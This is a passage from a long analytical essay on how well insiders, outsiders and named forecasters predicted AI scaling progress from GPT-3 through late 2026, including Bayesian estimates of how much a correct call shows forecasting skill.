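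The dates show that such people had little effect on the best-known forecasts. The accurate forecasts by Steinhardt and Metaculus date from 17 July, before GPT-4 had finished training. OpenAI's staff could have tested partly trained versions by then, but there was no finished model to leak. Tournament participants could change their forecasts until the end of October, by which time dozens of people had used GPT-4, but both groups still underestimated progress on MMLU.

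Public news made a bigger difference. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters saw only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva had just passed 50%, and Steinhardt suspected that the AI experts gave higher forecasts partly because they had heard about it before they submitted them. One forecaster later cited Steinhardt's blog, which described the first year's large errors, as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

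Rumours about GPT-4 misled people as much as they informed them. In 2021 the head of a chip company said he understood from OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, and charts showing this number spread widely until Altman dismissed it in January 2023. Five days before the release, a Microsoft executive in Germany said that GPT-4 was coming the following week and would handle video. He was right about the date, but GPT-4 accepted only text and images as input. Marcus got better information by talking to people who had tried the model.

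Being an insider didn't guarantee access either. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester, later reported that a member of OpenAI's board had not tried GPT-4 when he contacted her to raise concerns about its safety.

Other companies had secrets too, and relying on public evidence misled Branwen about DeepMind. In October 2020, he took the absence of published rivals to GPT-3 as a sign that DeepMind didn't believe in scaling. DeepMind dates Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, to December 2020 but didn't announce it for another year. Someone inside DeepMind would have known that the company was already changing course.

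To allow for such delays, Branwen had suggested a rough rule that a new research paper is at least six months behind the best work inside the laboratories, and a free service with no login is at least two years behind. The delays of seven months for GPT-4 and a year for Gopher both fit the first part of the rule. An outsider who followed it in late 2022 would not have known what GPT-4 could do, but would have assumed that something better than ChatGPT already existed.

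Unpublished analysis mattered as well as unreleased AI models. Tom Davidson, who later revised Cotra's forecast, had the basic version of his own forecasting model in a spreadsheet by December 2021, according to someone who worked on it. He published it two months after ChatGPT's release, so his colleagues knew the argument more than a year before the public could read it. But he based the model on published trends in compute and efficiency.

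### Surprise inside OpenAI

Jack Clark, who left OpenAI with Amodei to co-found Anthropic, gives the best testimony for the explanation that insiders had better information. He told Big Technology that the strangest thing about Anthropic's early days was "how inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside". They had worked on the scaling laws and could see a path to good models. Clark said this in 2025, when Anthropic already had billions of dollars in revenue, and he was describing a time after GPT-3.

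Statements made closer to the events show more doubt. OpenAI's first big success with scale was a program that played the video game Dota 2. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders, recalled in an interview quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that some colleagues had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end, and that it was "a big surprise" when existing methods worked extremely well at a large enough scale. Greg Brockman, another founder, said of the same project, "We kept waiting to hit a wall," which suggests the team was not certain of the scaling hypothesis.

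In early 2020, Hao reported that when OpenAI's employees voted on when human-level AI would arrive, their estimates differed widely. They shared much of the company's unpublished work, so that work evidently didn't settle the question for them. In 2019, Amodei had thought scaling was about as likely to fail as to succeed, and he was fairly restrained about GPT-2 when it came out. He was far more enthusiastic about GPT-3 and told *The New York Times* that it had an "emergent quality".

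Insiders were most clearly wrong about ChatGPT. Branwen claims in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that nobody at OpenAI foresaw its popularity, and the company's staff have largely confirmed this. John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal said its use had surprised them all, and that people who work on the models all the time forget how surprising they can be to others. *The Atlantic* later reported that employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

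The staff misjudged how the public would react to ChatGPT, although they knew what the model could do and had already seen GPT-4 do better. Their surprise shows that any advantage they had in forecasting models' abilities didn't extend to predicting people's reactions, but it doesn't show that they lacked that advantage. Branwen, who had no inside access, made much the same mistake.

Close contact with OpenAI didn't always help people predict its models' abilities either. Bill Gates had been meeting with the company since 2016. In mid-2022 he challenged it to build an AI that could pass an advanced high-school biology exam, which he expected to take two or three years. OpenAI did it in a few months, and GPT-4 got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right.

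### What the secrets added for each model

Public information was enough to expect that a much larger model would predict text better, and at least two outsiders came close to predicting GPT-3's size. Inside information helped with predicting when the model would arrive and knowing that OpenAI would pay for it. OpenAI staff also had early access to evidence of in-context learning, which nobody had forecast in detail. Employees who spoke confidently about language models in the spring of 2020 may have been describing results they had already seen, so they deserve little credit for foresight. People who backed scaling in 2017 or 2018 deserve more, because they had little evidence to go on. Much of that evidence was published, and others who read the same papers didn't reach the same conclusion.

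How much inside knowledge could have helped someone forecast GPT-4 depends on the date of the forecast. Branwen's two essays, Kokotajlo's scenario and Steinhardt's forecasts all came before August 2022 and cited public evidence. Inside information could have improved Steinhardt's central estimate for MMLU only slightly, although it would have let him be much more certain. From August onwards, people with access to GPT-4 could report its abilities instead of predicting them. A confident statement about the model from the following seven months counts as a forecast only if the person who made it had not used GPT-4 or heard from someone who had.

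## Whether the dividing line was the Bay Area

Aschenbrenner claimed that most of the people who understood where AI was heading were in San Francisco and the AI labs. If location made the difference, believers should have been rare elsewhere and doubters rare in the Bay Area. The table sorts some of the best-known people and groups by where they worked between 2019 and 2022.

| | Bay Area | Elsewhere |
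|---|---|---|
| Backed scaling for language models | OpenAI and, from 2021, Anthropic (San Francisco); Scott Alexander | Gwern Branwen ("the middle of nowhere"); EleutherAI (online, from several countries); Daniel Kokotajlo (for a London research group, until 2022) |
| Doubted it, or expected less than happened | Google Brain's leaders and François Chollet (Mountain View); Jacob Steinhardt and Eliezer Yudkowsky (Berkeley) | Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (New York University); Yann LeCun (New York); Emily Bender (Seattle); Alexander Koller (Saarbrücken, Germany) |

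All four groups include well-known people, so location alone can't explain the split. But the Bay Area doubters were mostly milder. Google Brain's leaders acted as though scaling was not urgent, and Steinhardt expected less progress on MATH than occurred. Most of the outspoken academic critics worked elsewhere, which gives Aschenbrenner's claim some support.

EleutherAI, a volunteer group, formed in 2020 to build open versions of models like GPT-3 and released GPT-J in 2021. Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling-laws paper, belongs to both the Bay Area and outside groups, because he was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore while he worked with OpenAI.

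Two other candidates, Shane Legg and Rich Sutton, count as believers only if believing in computing power is enough. Legg co-founded DeepMind in London. Branwen recalls in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that Legg's old blog posts predicted the first generalist system around 2019, agents with roughly human abilities around 2025 and human-level AI by 2030. The first two dates have held up well. But Legg also expected brain research to supply much of the design, and very little of the GPT models' design came from it. Sutton, in Edmonton, argued for computing power in general but never came to believe in language models.

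Branwen is the strongest counterexample to the geographical claim, because he only began spending much time in the Bay Area in May 2025. He first met the argument from computing power in the mid-2000s, in books by Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and thought it was "magical thinking". Over the next decade he kept reading new papers and noticed that datasets and networks were growing, and that researchers had gone from training on one graphics card to training on eight. He changed his mind gradually, as developments kept fitting Moravec's view better than his own. Everything he describes reading was public. He gave this account years later, but it fits what he wrote in 2020.

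### Yudkowsky and neural networks

Yudkowsky was not a scaling believer, though he lived in Berkeley, had founded the website where many believers wrote, and took the prospect of powerful AI very seriously. In 2008 he mocked people who presented neural networks as a revolutionary idea, pointing out that they had failed to produce real AI for 30 years. Readers still disagree about what he meant. Some think he expected neural networks never to produce real AI. Others say he thought they might work someday but would be very hard to make safe, and that he was wrong only about how soon they would work.

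Yudkowsky's position just before GPT-4 is better documented. In late 2021, he told Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that GPT-3 was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction about it" (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). But he was not convinced that developers could get human-level performance by extending the same design to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. Nobody has built such a model, so this doubt can't be scored.

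Yudkowsky's view was also compatible with large improvements in language models. Ngo asked him to imagine a later GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky replied that it could do this with arguments from the internet and still be unable to do science.

At about the same time, he made another guess that was easier to check. On hearing that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, he suggested that adding layers had basically stopped improving the output. That was wrong, since GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3. About two weeks after the release, he told Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected this approach to go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. He had expected a machine to need further discoveries on the scale of the transformer before it came this close to general intelligence, but OpenAI seemed to have used much the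 same design with what he guessed was 20 times the compute.

Still, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports that he thought a future GPT combined with "a few other things" could threaten humanity's existence, and that his Machine Intelligence Research Institute had turned some of its attention to transformers because of OpenAI's work. Living near the believers may have kept him well informed, but he wasn't one of them, and he gave more weight than they did to ideas that nobody had discovered yet.

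### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines

Yudkowsky had expected too little from scaling, but in December 2025 he accused Open Philanthropy, the San Francisco grant-maker where Ajeya Cotra wrote her report, of having expected powerful AI too late. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that the organization, along with effective altruists in Oxford, had let bad timelines control its funding and had promoted them over saner views. His main example was Cotra's median of about 30 years. He had a stake in the dispute, as he recalled staff telling him that views like hers would affect his institute's chances of a grant.

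He invited others to prove him wrong by showing that people with shorter timelines had held real power over money or publicity before ChatGPT. Letting staff disagree in discussions did not count, and neither did publishing a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2036. He compared publishing such an estimate to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within the week.

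Some people in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* accepted part of the criticism. One, a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed that "30 years" was a fair summary of the organization's view in 2020. But the researcher doubted that this view had much effect on technical grants, because funders usually want to prepare for scenarios in which AI comes soon. The researcher had also once asked for the opinion of someone at Open Philanthropy, who refused to give it for fear that grantees would adopt it.

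Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the organization's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, pointed to forecasts on his blog, Cold Takes, which had put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. By the time of the dispute, he thought it more likely than not that it would arrive by about 2031, and he accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad. But he knew of very few people who had published equally specific forecasts that looked better. One was Kokotajlo, who he now thought had been more correct in an old exchange between them. Karnofsky also said he had spent a lot of time working out what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained.

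The charge against Oxford held up least well. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves of when they expected human-level AI, without seeing one another's answers. Their median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. They did not control Open Philanthropy's money, so the exercise doesn't meet Yudkowsky's test. But it shows that a group in England had much shorter timelines than those in the report published in San Francisco three years later. Another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, remembered a few leading safety researchers arguing in 2017 that scaling would bring human-level AI within five years. He thought they had been right about the approach but much too early about the date.

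Yudkowsky suspected that superforecasters had guessed what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear and said it. A commenter replied that the superforecasters had expected far less progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did. Their forecasts for the cost of the largest training runs were far below Cotra's, reaching only $300 million in 2050. Forecasters who wanted to please the funder would have given higher numbers. Yudkowsky conceded that he should shift somewhat towards thinking that superforecasters were simply worse at forecasting AI than Open Philanthropy.

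This was a good answer to the suspicion of flattery, and it suggests that people at Open Philanthropy understood AI spending better than skilled generalists did. It doesn't answer the main charge, because Yudkowsky was comparing people at Open Philanthropy with those who had expected powerful AI sooner, which superforecasters had not.

It is also too early to say whose dates were better. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software able to speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. He still expected such software around 2045, so he didn't think anything had refuted her median. Another commenter tried to compare Cotra's record with Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's half-joking bet with Bryan Caplan and a tweet from December 2022 suggested that he expected AI capable of killing everyone by about 2028 to 2030. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's forecast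 would prove better if such AI arrived before 2037 and Cotra's if it came later, and gave the earlier outcome a 55% chance. Yudkowsky objected that his position had been "I don't know," which he considered better than a detailed but wrong answer.

Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's report did argue for earlier dates, on the grounds that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten calls this reasoning "basically on the mark" because timelines did shorten, but notes that existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected and that the new kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind has not appeared.

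### Who acted on the idea

The best case for geography rests on who acted on the scaling hypothesis rather than who believed it. OpenAI, in San Francisco, committed its money and staff to scaling while richer laboratories held back. Amodei first saw networks keep improving as they grew at Baidu's laboratory in Sunnyvale, at the southern end of the Bay Area. The same laboratory produced Joel Hestness's 2017 study of scaling. When some of OpenAI's leading believers in scaling left to start Anthropic, they stayed in San Francisco.

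People nearby could also pick up the believers' confidence in conversation. Ngo visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018, two years before GPT-3, and remembered Paul Christiano being optimistic about language models, though he didn't know how far the work on GPT-2 had got. Branwen had nobody like that to talk to at home, and described the strain of having no colleagues to convince and of shouting at people on the internet who stayed wrong.

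The Bay Area had much of the money, computing power and engineering talent in American AI, so a company there was likely to be among the first to back any expensive idea that worked, even if people in the region judged ideas no better than anyone else. Google was also based there, yet it acted more slowly than OpenAI.

Believers also moved towards the companies that shared their views. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo after he wrote his scenario, and Branwen spent more time in the Bay Area after his interview with Dwarkesh Patel brought donations and offers of housing. Someone who counted believers in San Francisco today would therefore include people who formed their views elsewhere, and might credit the city for those views.

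### Employer, reading and theory

Employer separates believers from skeptics better than location does. OpenAI and Google Brain were in the same region but made very different bets on scaling. But employer doesn't account for Branwen, EleutherAI or Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, and people chose their employers partly because of what they already believed.

Reading habits help explain how outsiders could keep up. Branwen thought many commentators in 2020 had missed important results, especially Baidu's study, which they neglected because it had no immediate use. But close reading did not always lead people to believe in scaling. nostalgebraist knew the papers and the models' writing unusually well and still expected larger models to disappoint, and writing some of the most important papers did not convince all of Google's researchers.

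People's views on what drove progress are the best guide to which side they were on. Amodei, Sutskever and eventually Branwen thought that computing power mattered more than clever new designs, while Marcus and Yudkowsky expected AI to need further ideas. Branwen had made the same mistake for years. He blamed it partly on research papers, which tend to present a discovery as the result of insight and leave out the trial and error that computing power made possible. This test is partly circular, since a scaling believer is by definition someone who gave computing power great weight. Branwen's change of mind as results came in is more informative.

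People who shared a theory still disagreed about dates, though. Kokotajlo replaced the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030 instead of 2050. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model could give either answer, people were choosing the inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he agreed they still played a central part.

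For forecasts with a date and a number, how quickly people learned from mistakes may have mattered more than their theory. Steinhardt wrote in the 2025 discussion that progress on the MATH benchmark had surprised basically everyone, and that the better forecasters adjusted quickly after the first surprise and were mostly well calibrated from then on. Steinhardt, who was in Berkeley, adjusted quickly, as did Metaculus users around the world, while Hypermind's contestants adjusted too little.

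## How much skill one correct trend can show

Steinhardt and the Metaculus users answered similar questions several times, so we can check whether they learned from their mistakes. Most scaling believers owe their reputation to a single prediction, that language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. We can roughly calculate how much that prediction should raise our trust in them, but their later forecasts are a better test.

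### Ten outcomes from one trend

Suppose in 2020 believers gave an 80% chance that language models would keep improving at the same rate up to GPT-4, and skeptics gave 20%. The models did keep improving. Believers gave this outcome four times the probability skeptics did, so someone who initially trusted both sides equally should now favour the believers by 4 to 1.

The true ratio may well be smaller, because few people on either side published a probability. Amodei remembers being about 50% confident in 2019. The ratio would then be 2.5 to 1 against a skeptic who was 20% confident, but only 1.25 to 1 against a milder skeptic who was 40% confident.

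Believers can also list many later successes, including GPT-4's scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and the bar exam, and the bets they won partly because language models improved, but the same trend produced most of these. If ten such outcomes were independent, and believers had given each an 80% chance while skeptics gave it 20%, the likelihood ratio would be 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. But a skeptic who doubted the trend could have agreed from the start that a model that stayed on it would do well on these tests. For that skeptic, the test results add no evidence once the trend has held, and the ratio stays at 4 to 1.

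Outcomes often overlap only in part. A standard formula in statistics estimates how many independent outcomes a group of overlapping ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of outcomes and ρ is the average correlation between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always turn out the same way. Ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.9 count as 10/9.1, or about 1.1, independent outcomes. Raising 4 to that power gives a ratio of 4.6 to 1.

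| Correlation | Ten outcomes count as | Ratio in favour of believers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | about 140 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | about 12 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 |

Adding more outcomes of the same kind provides little extra evidence. At a correlation of 0.9, a thousand of them count as about 1.1 independent outcomes. The formula comes from estimating the precision of an average of correlated measurements, so it is only a rough guide to how much to discount evidence. Nobody has measured the correlation. A figure of 0.9 seems reasonable for one model's exam scores, but too high for an image bet and an Olympiad medal that depended on different programs.

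Believers can fairly claim more than one success if they predicted both that loss would keep falling and that lower loss would bring useful abilities. nostalgebraist accepted the first prediction but doubted that the second would amount to much. If believers gave the first an 80% chance, and the second an 80% chance if the first came true, while skeptics gave 20% in each case, then the likelihood ratio when both come true is 16 to 1 in the believers' favor.

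### From a correct call to a skilled forecaster

These ratios compare two sides on one question. To estimate how likely it is that a person who got it right has an informational edge, meaning knowledge or a method that would let them beat others repeatedly, we also need to know how rare such people are and how often everyone else gets lucky.

Suppose 10% of forecasters are skilled, and skilled forecasters are right about 80% of their bold claims, while the rest are right about 30%. Out of 1,000 forecasters, 100 are skilled, and 80 of them get their first claim right. So do 270 of the other 900. Of the 350 forecasters who were right, only 80, or 23%, are skilled.

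On a second, independent question, 64 of the 80 skilled people are right again, as are 81 of the 270 others. Skilled people make up 44% of those who are right twice, and 68% of those who are also right on a third independent question.

| Assumptions | One success | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% are skilled; skilled right 80% of the time, others 30% | 23% | 44% | 68% |
| The same, but only 2% are skilled | 5% | 13% | 28% |
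| The same, but 30% are skilled | 53% | 75% | 89% |
| The same as the first row, but others are right 10% of the time | 47% | 88% | 98% |
| The same as the first row, but others are right 60% of the time | 13% | 16% | 21% |

Much of the disagreement about the believers concerns the last two rows. One success is impressive if almost nobody without real insight would have backed scaling, but even three prove little if any optimist could have done it by extending a trend line. The right figure probably changed over time. A lucky guess was less likely in 2017, when no one had published a curve for large language models that forecasters could extend, than in 2021, when simple extrapolation was a serious competitor to expert judgment. The selection argument also applies, because people who guessed wrong in 2017 have mostly been forgotten.

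Three correct predictions that all follow from one trend should count as one success. Even ten correct predictions with a correlation of 0.9 would raise the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 10% to only 25%.

A failed forecast lowers the chance that someone is skilled. In the first row, a skilled forecaster is wrong 20% of the time and the others are wrong 70% of the time, so someone with one success and one independent failure has an 8% chance of being skilled, slightly lower than before they made any forecasts. The believers' record on questions that came after GPT-4 therefore matters too.

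### The same forecasters on later questions

Several of them have made dated forecasts since then, and those forecasts missed in both directions. The revenue figures below are one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025: best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| Amodei, March 2025: share of code that AI would be writing in three to six months | 90% | Well short | Too high |
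| AI 2027: OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| Cotra, December 2024: revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | Much too low |
| Cotra, January 2026: length of software task that AI can finish half the time by the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About a work week by November | Too low |
| Kokotajlo's model, August 2026: chance that AI is speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold in November | Under 4% | Probably happened at Anthropic | Too low |

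AI 2027 is the follow-up to Kokotajlo's largely accurate 2021 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the numerical forecasts ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change they had expected within a year would take about 18 months. Most of the descriptive forecasts did better. For instance, they expected personal assistants that could order a meal online to struggle to attract users, while more specialized coding agents began to change how programmers work.

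The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging the 15 separate forecasts instead gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, and the group didn't want one subject to dominate. Because of a mistake in a graph, the group's published line for the length of programming task that AI can complete was also steeper than its forecasting model implied. The actual length grew at 1.04 times the model's pace, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published line. The published line is the fairer standard, because that is what readers saw.

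Amodei's forecast about code did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* judged it false in any sense that matters, since counting lines of code is not a useful measure. The direction was right, as coding agents became far more popular over the following year, but the date was badly wrong. Most of the forecasts about 2025 in the same review overestimated AI. Marcus was right that no system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* also warns of a selection effect, because people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to expect the most from AI.

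Anthropic also expected AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety group whose staff also take rapid progress seriously, gave this about a 6% chance. Believers in fast progress make different forecasts, so one forecast's success or failure doesn't apply to all of them.

### Revenue, public opinion and a survey of 421 people

Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of what people usually say about AI forecasters. The 421 people who took the same survey also underestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $16 billion.

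Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculated that even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that revenue growth at the leading companies has since sped up, from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Cotra's forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion. If the eightfold rate lasted all year, revenue would reach about $244 billion, so her forecast would again be much too low, though the result would fall within the range she allowed for.

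The survey's respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Kokotajlo's group made a similar error, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls their biggest. The group also expected China to combine its AI companies into a single national effort by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had. Branwen's worst forecast and Kokotajlo's largest miss of 2021 were also about how companies and the public would behave, so predicting such behavior looks like a lasting weakness.

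The survey is a more direct test of whether expecting fast progress makes someone a better forecaster. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They scored slightly worse than those who expected this later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all respondents expected it by 2040, so this was not a comparison with skeptics like Marcus. Cotra came third out of 421 despite her revenue forecast, and that ranking is better evidence of her skill than membership in either group would be.

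Aschenbrenner's record after two years is also mixed. *Situational Awareness* predicted that more computing power and better algorithms would each make training about three times more effective every year. Reviewers have found that pace roughly right, although individual models were up to a factor of three above or below the predicted trend. Spending on data centres exceeded the essay's projections. But Aschenbrenner expected revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous count that March was $60 billion.

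The essay also predicted that freely downloadable models would fall behind as American companies guarded their methods. Instead, Chinese developers stayed within perhaps three to six months of the best private models. The essay used the predicted gap to argue that protecting those methods would give the United States a lasting advantage, so this error weakens its political argument more than its technical one. Its central forecast, that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, is not due yet.

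### Forecasts that were too cautious in 2026

The errors about AI's abilities changed direction in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a programming task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time. When Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, the best model's was about five hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) appeared less than two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours. Cotra now guessed that the longest time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

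*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the January forecast was too low and the March one is probably too high. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

In August, Cotra also checked ten more varied predictions from January. She had given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence reports that AI had already done two of the easier five, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, writing a simple visual novel. One of the harder five was to write a mathematics paper. She felt that AI had met this one in spirit because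 it was settling open questions, though it might not explain the results well enough to write the paper. She would not have been very surprised to see AI make a convincing festival-style short film by the end of the year, but it was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead, but the results on the ten tasks fit her original probabilities fairly well.

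Kokotajlo's group postponed its dates during 2025, when progress was slower than in its scenario, and then brought them forward again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the same surprise, with two successive generations of models performing better than expected.

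By August the group estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of AI 2027's pace. The rise from 65% somewhat overstates the improvement, because the group had dropped some older forecasts from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores.

The largest surprise came in November. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this meant a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a result was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their own model. A 4% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.92,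 close to the worst possible score of 1.

METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, the group was wrong to lose confidence in its original scenario. But readers who followed the group's advice would have pushed their plans back in 2025 and brought them forward twice in 2026. Good forecasters make such revisions when evidence changes, but so do people who follow the latest news too closely. A few more years of scored forecasts would help to tell the two apart.

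### What AI can do in late 2026

Models now do very well on problems whose answers a computer can check. Several systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and by August AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

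Tasks that require judgment are harder for AI models. In METR's tests, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none of the models met the organization's standard for its employees.

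### Whether later progress vindicates scaling

Believers can reasonably see all this as vindication. Skeptics said language models would stall, but the models are still improving quickly six years after GPT-3. The newest systems are still large neural networks that first learn to predict text. The reasoning models also rely on reinforcement learning, which takes a great deal of computing power, and Amodei says his 2017 memo covered reinforcement learning too. On this view, developers found another way to turn computing power into abilities, as believers had always expected.

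The opposing view is based on the scaling hypothesis's original claim that more parameters, data and computing power would be enough. AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. The estimate is very uncertain because companies keep these figures secret. But if it is right, models improved greatly at programming and mathematics during a year when the largest training runs hardly grew. Someone who had only the 2020 curves would have expected little progress from such a small increase.

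The uneven results also fit this view. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and models have improved most in those subjects. By contrast, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in law, biology and common sense without anyone building a reward for each subject. A believer can reply that reinforcement learning achieves little without a large model to start from. That is probably true, but it shows only that scale is necessary, not that it is enough.

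The speed-up at Anthropic raises a similar problem. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the developer uses it. If AI doubles the overall pace of progress only by helping researchers find better methods, efficiency has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. That would vindicate people who predicted that AI would speed up its own development, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether making GPT-3 bigger was enough.

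If reinforcement learning is just more scaling, recent progress supports the scaling hypothesis but adds little evidence of the forecasters' skill, because it largely repeats their earlier success. If it is a separate development, the hypothesis gets less credit, but anyone who predicted that development has a second success that is closer to independent. Kokotajlo has a good claim to such a success, because his 2021 scenario had developers turning from larger models to longer reasoning by 2025. Someone who only expected AI to keep improving was also right both times, but general optimism would have been enough for that.
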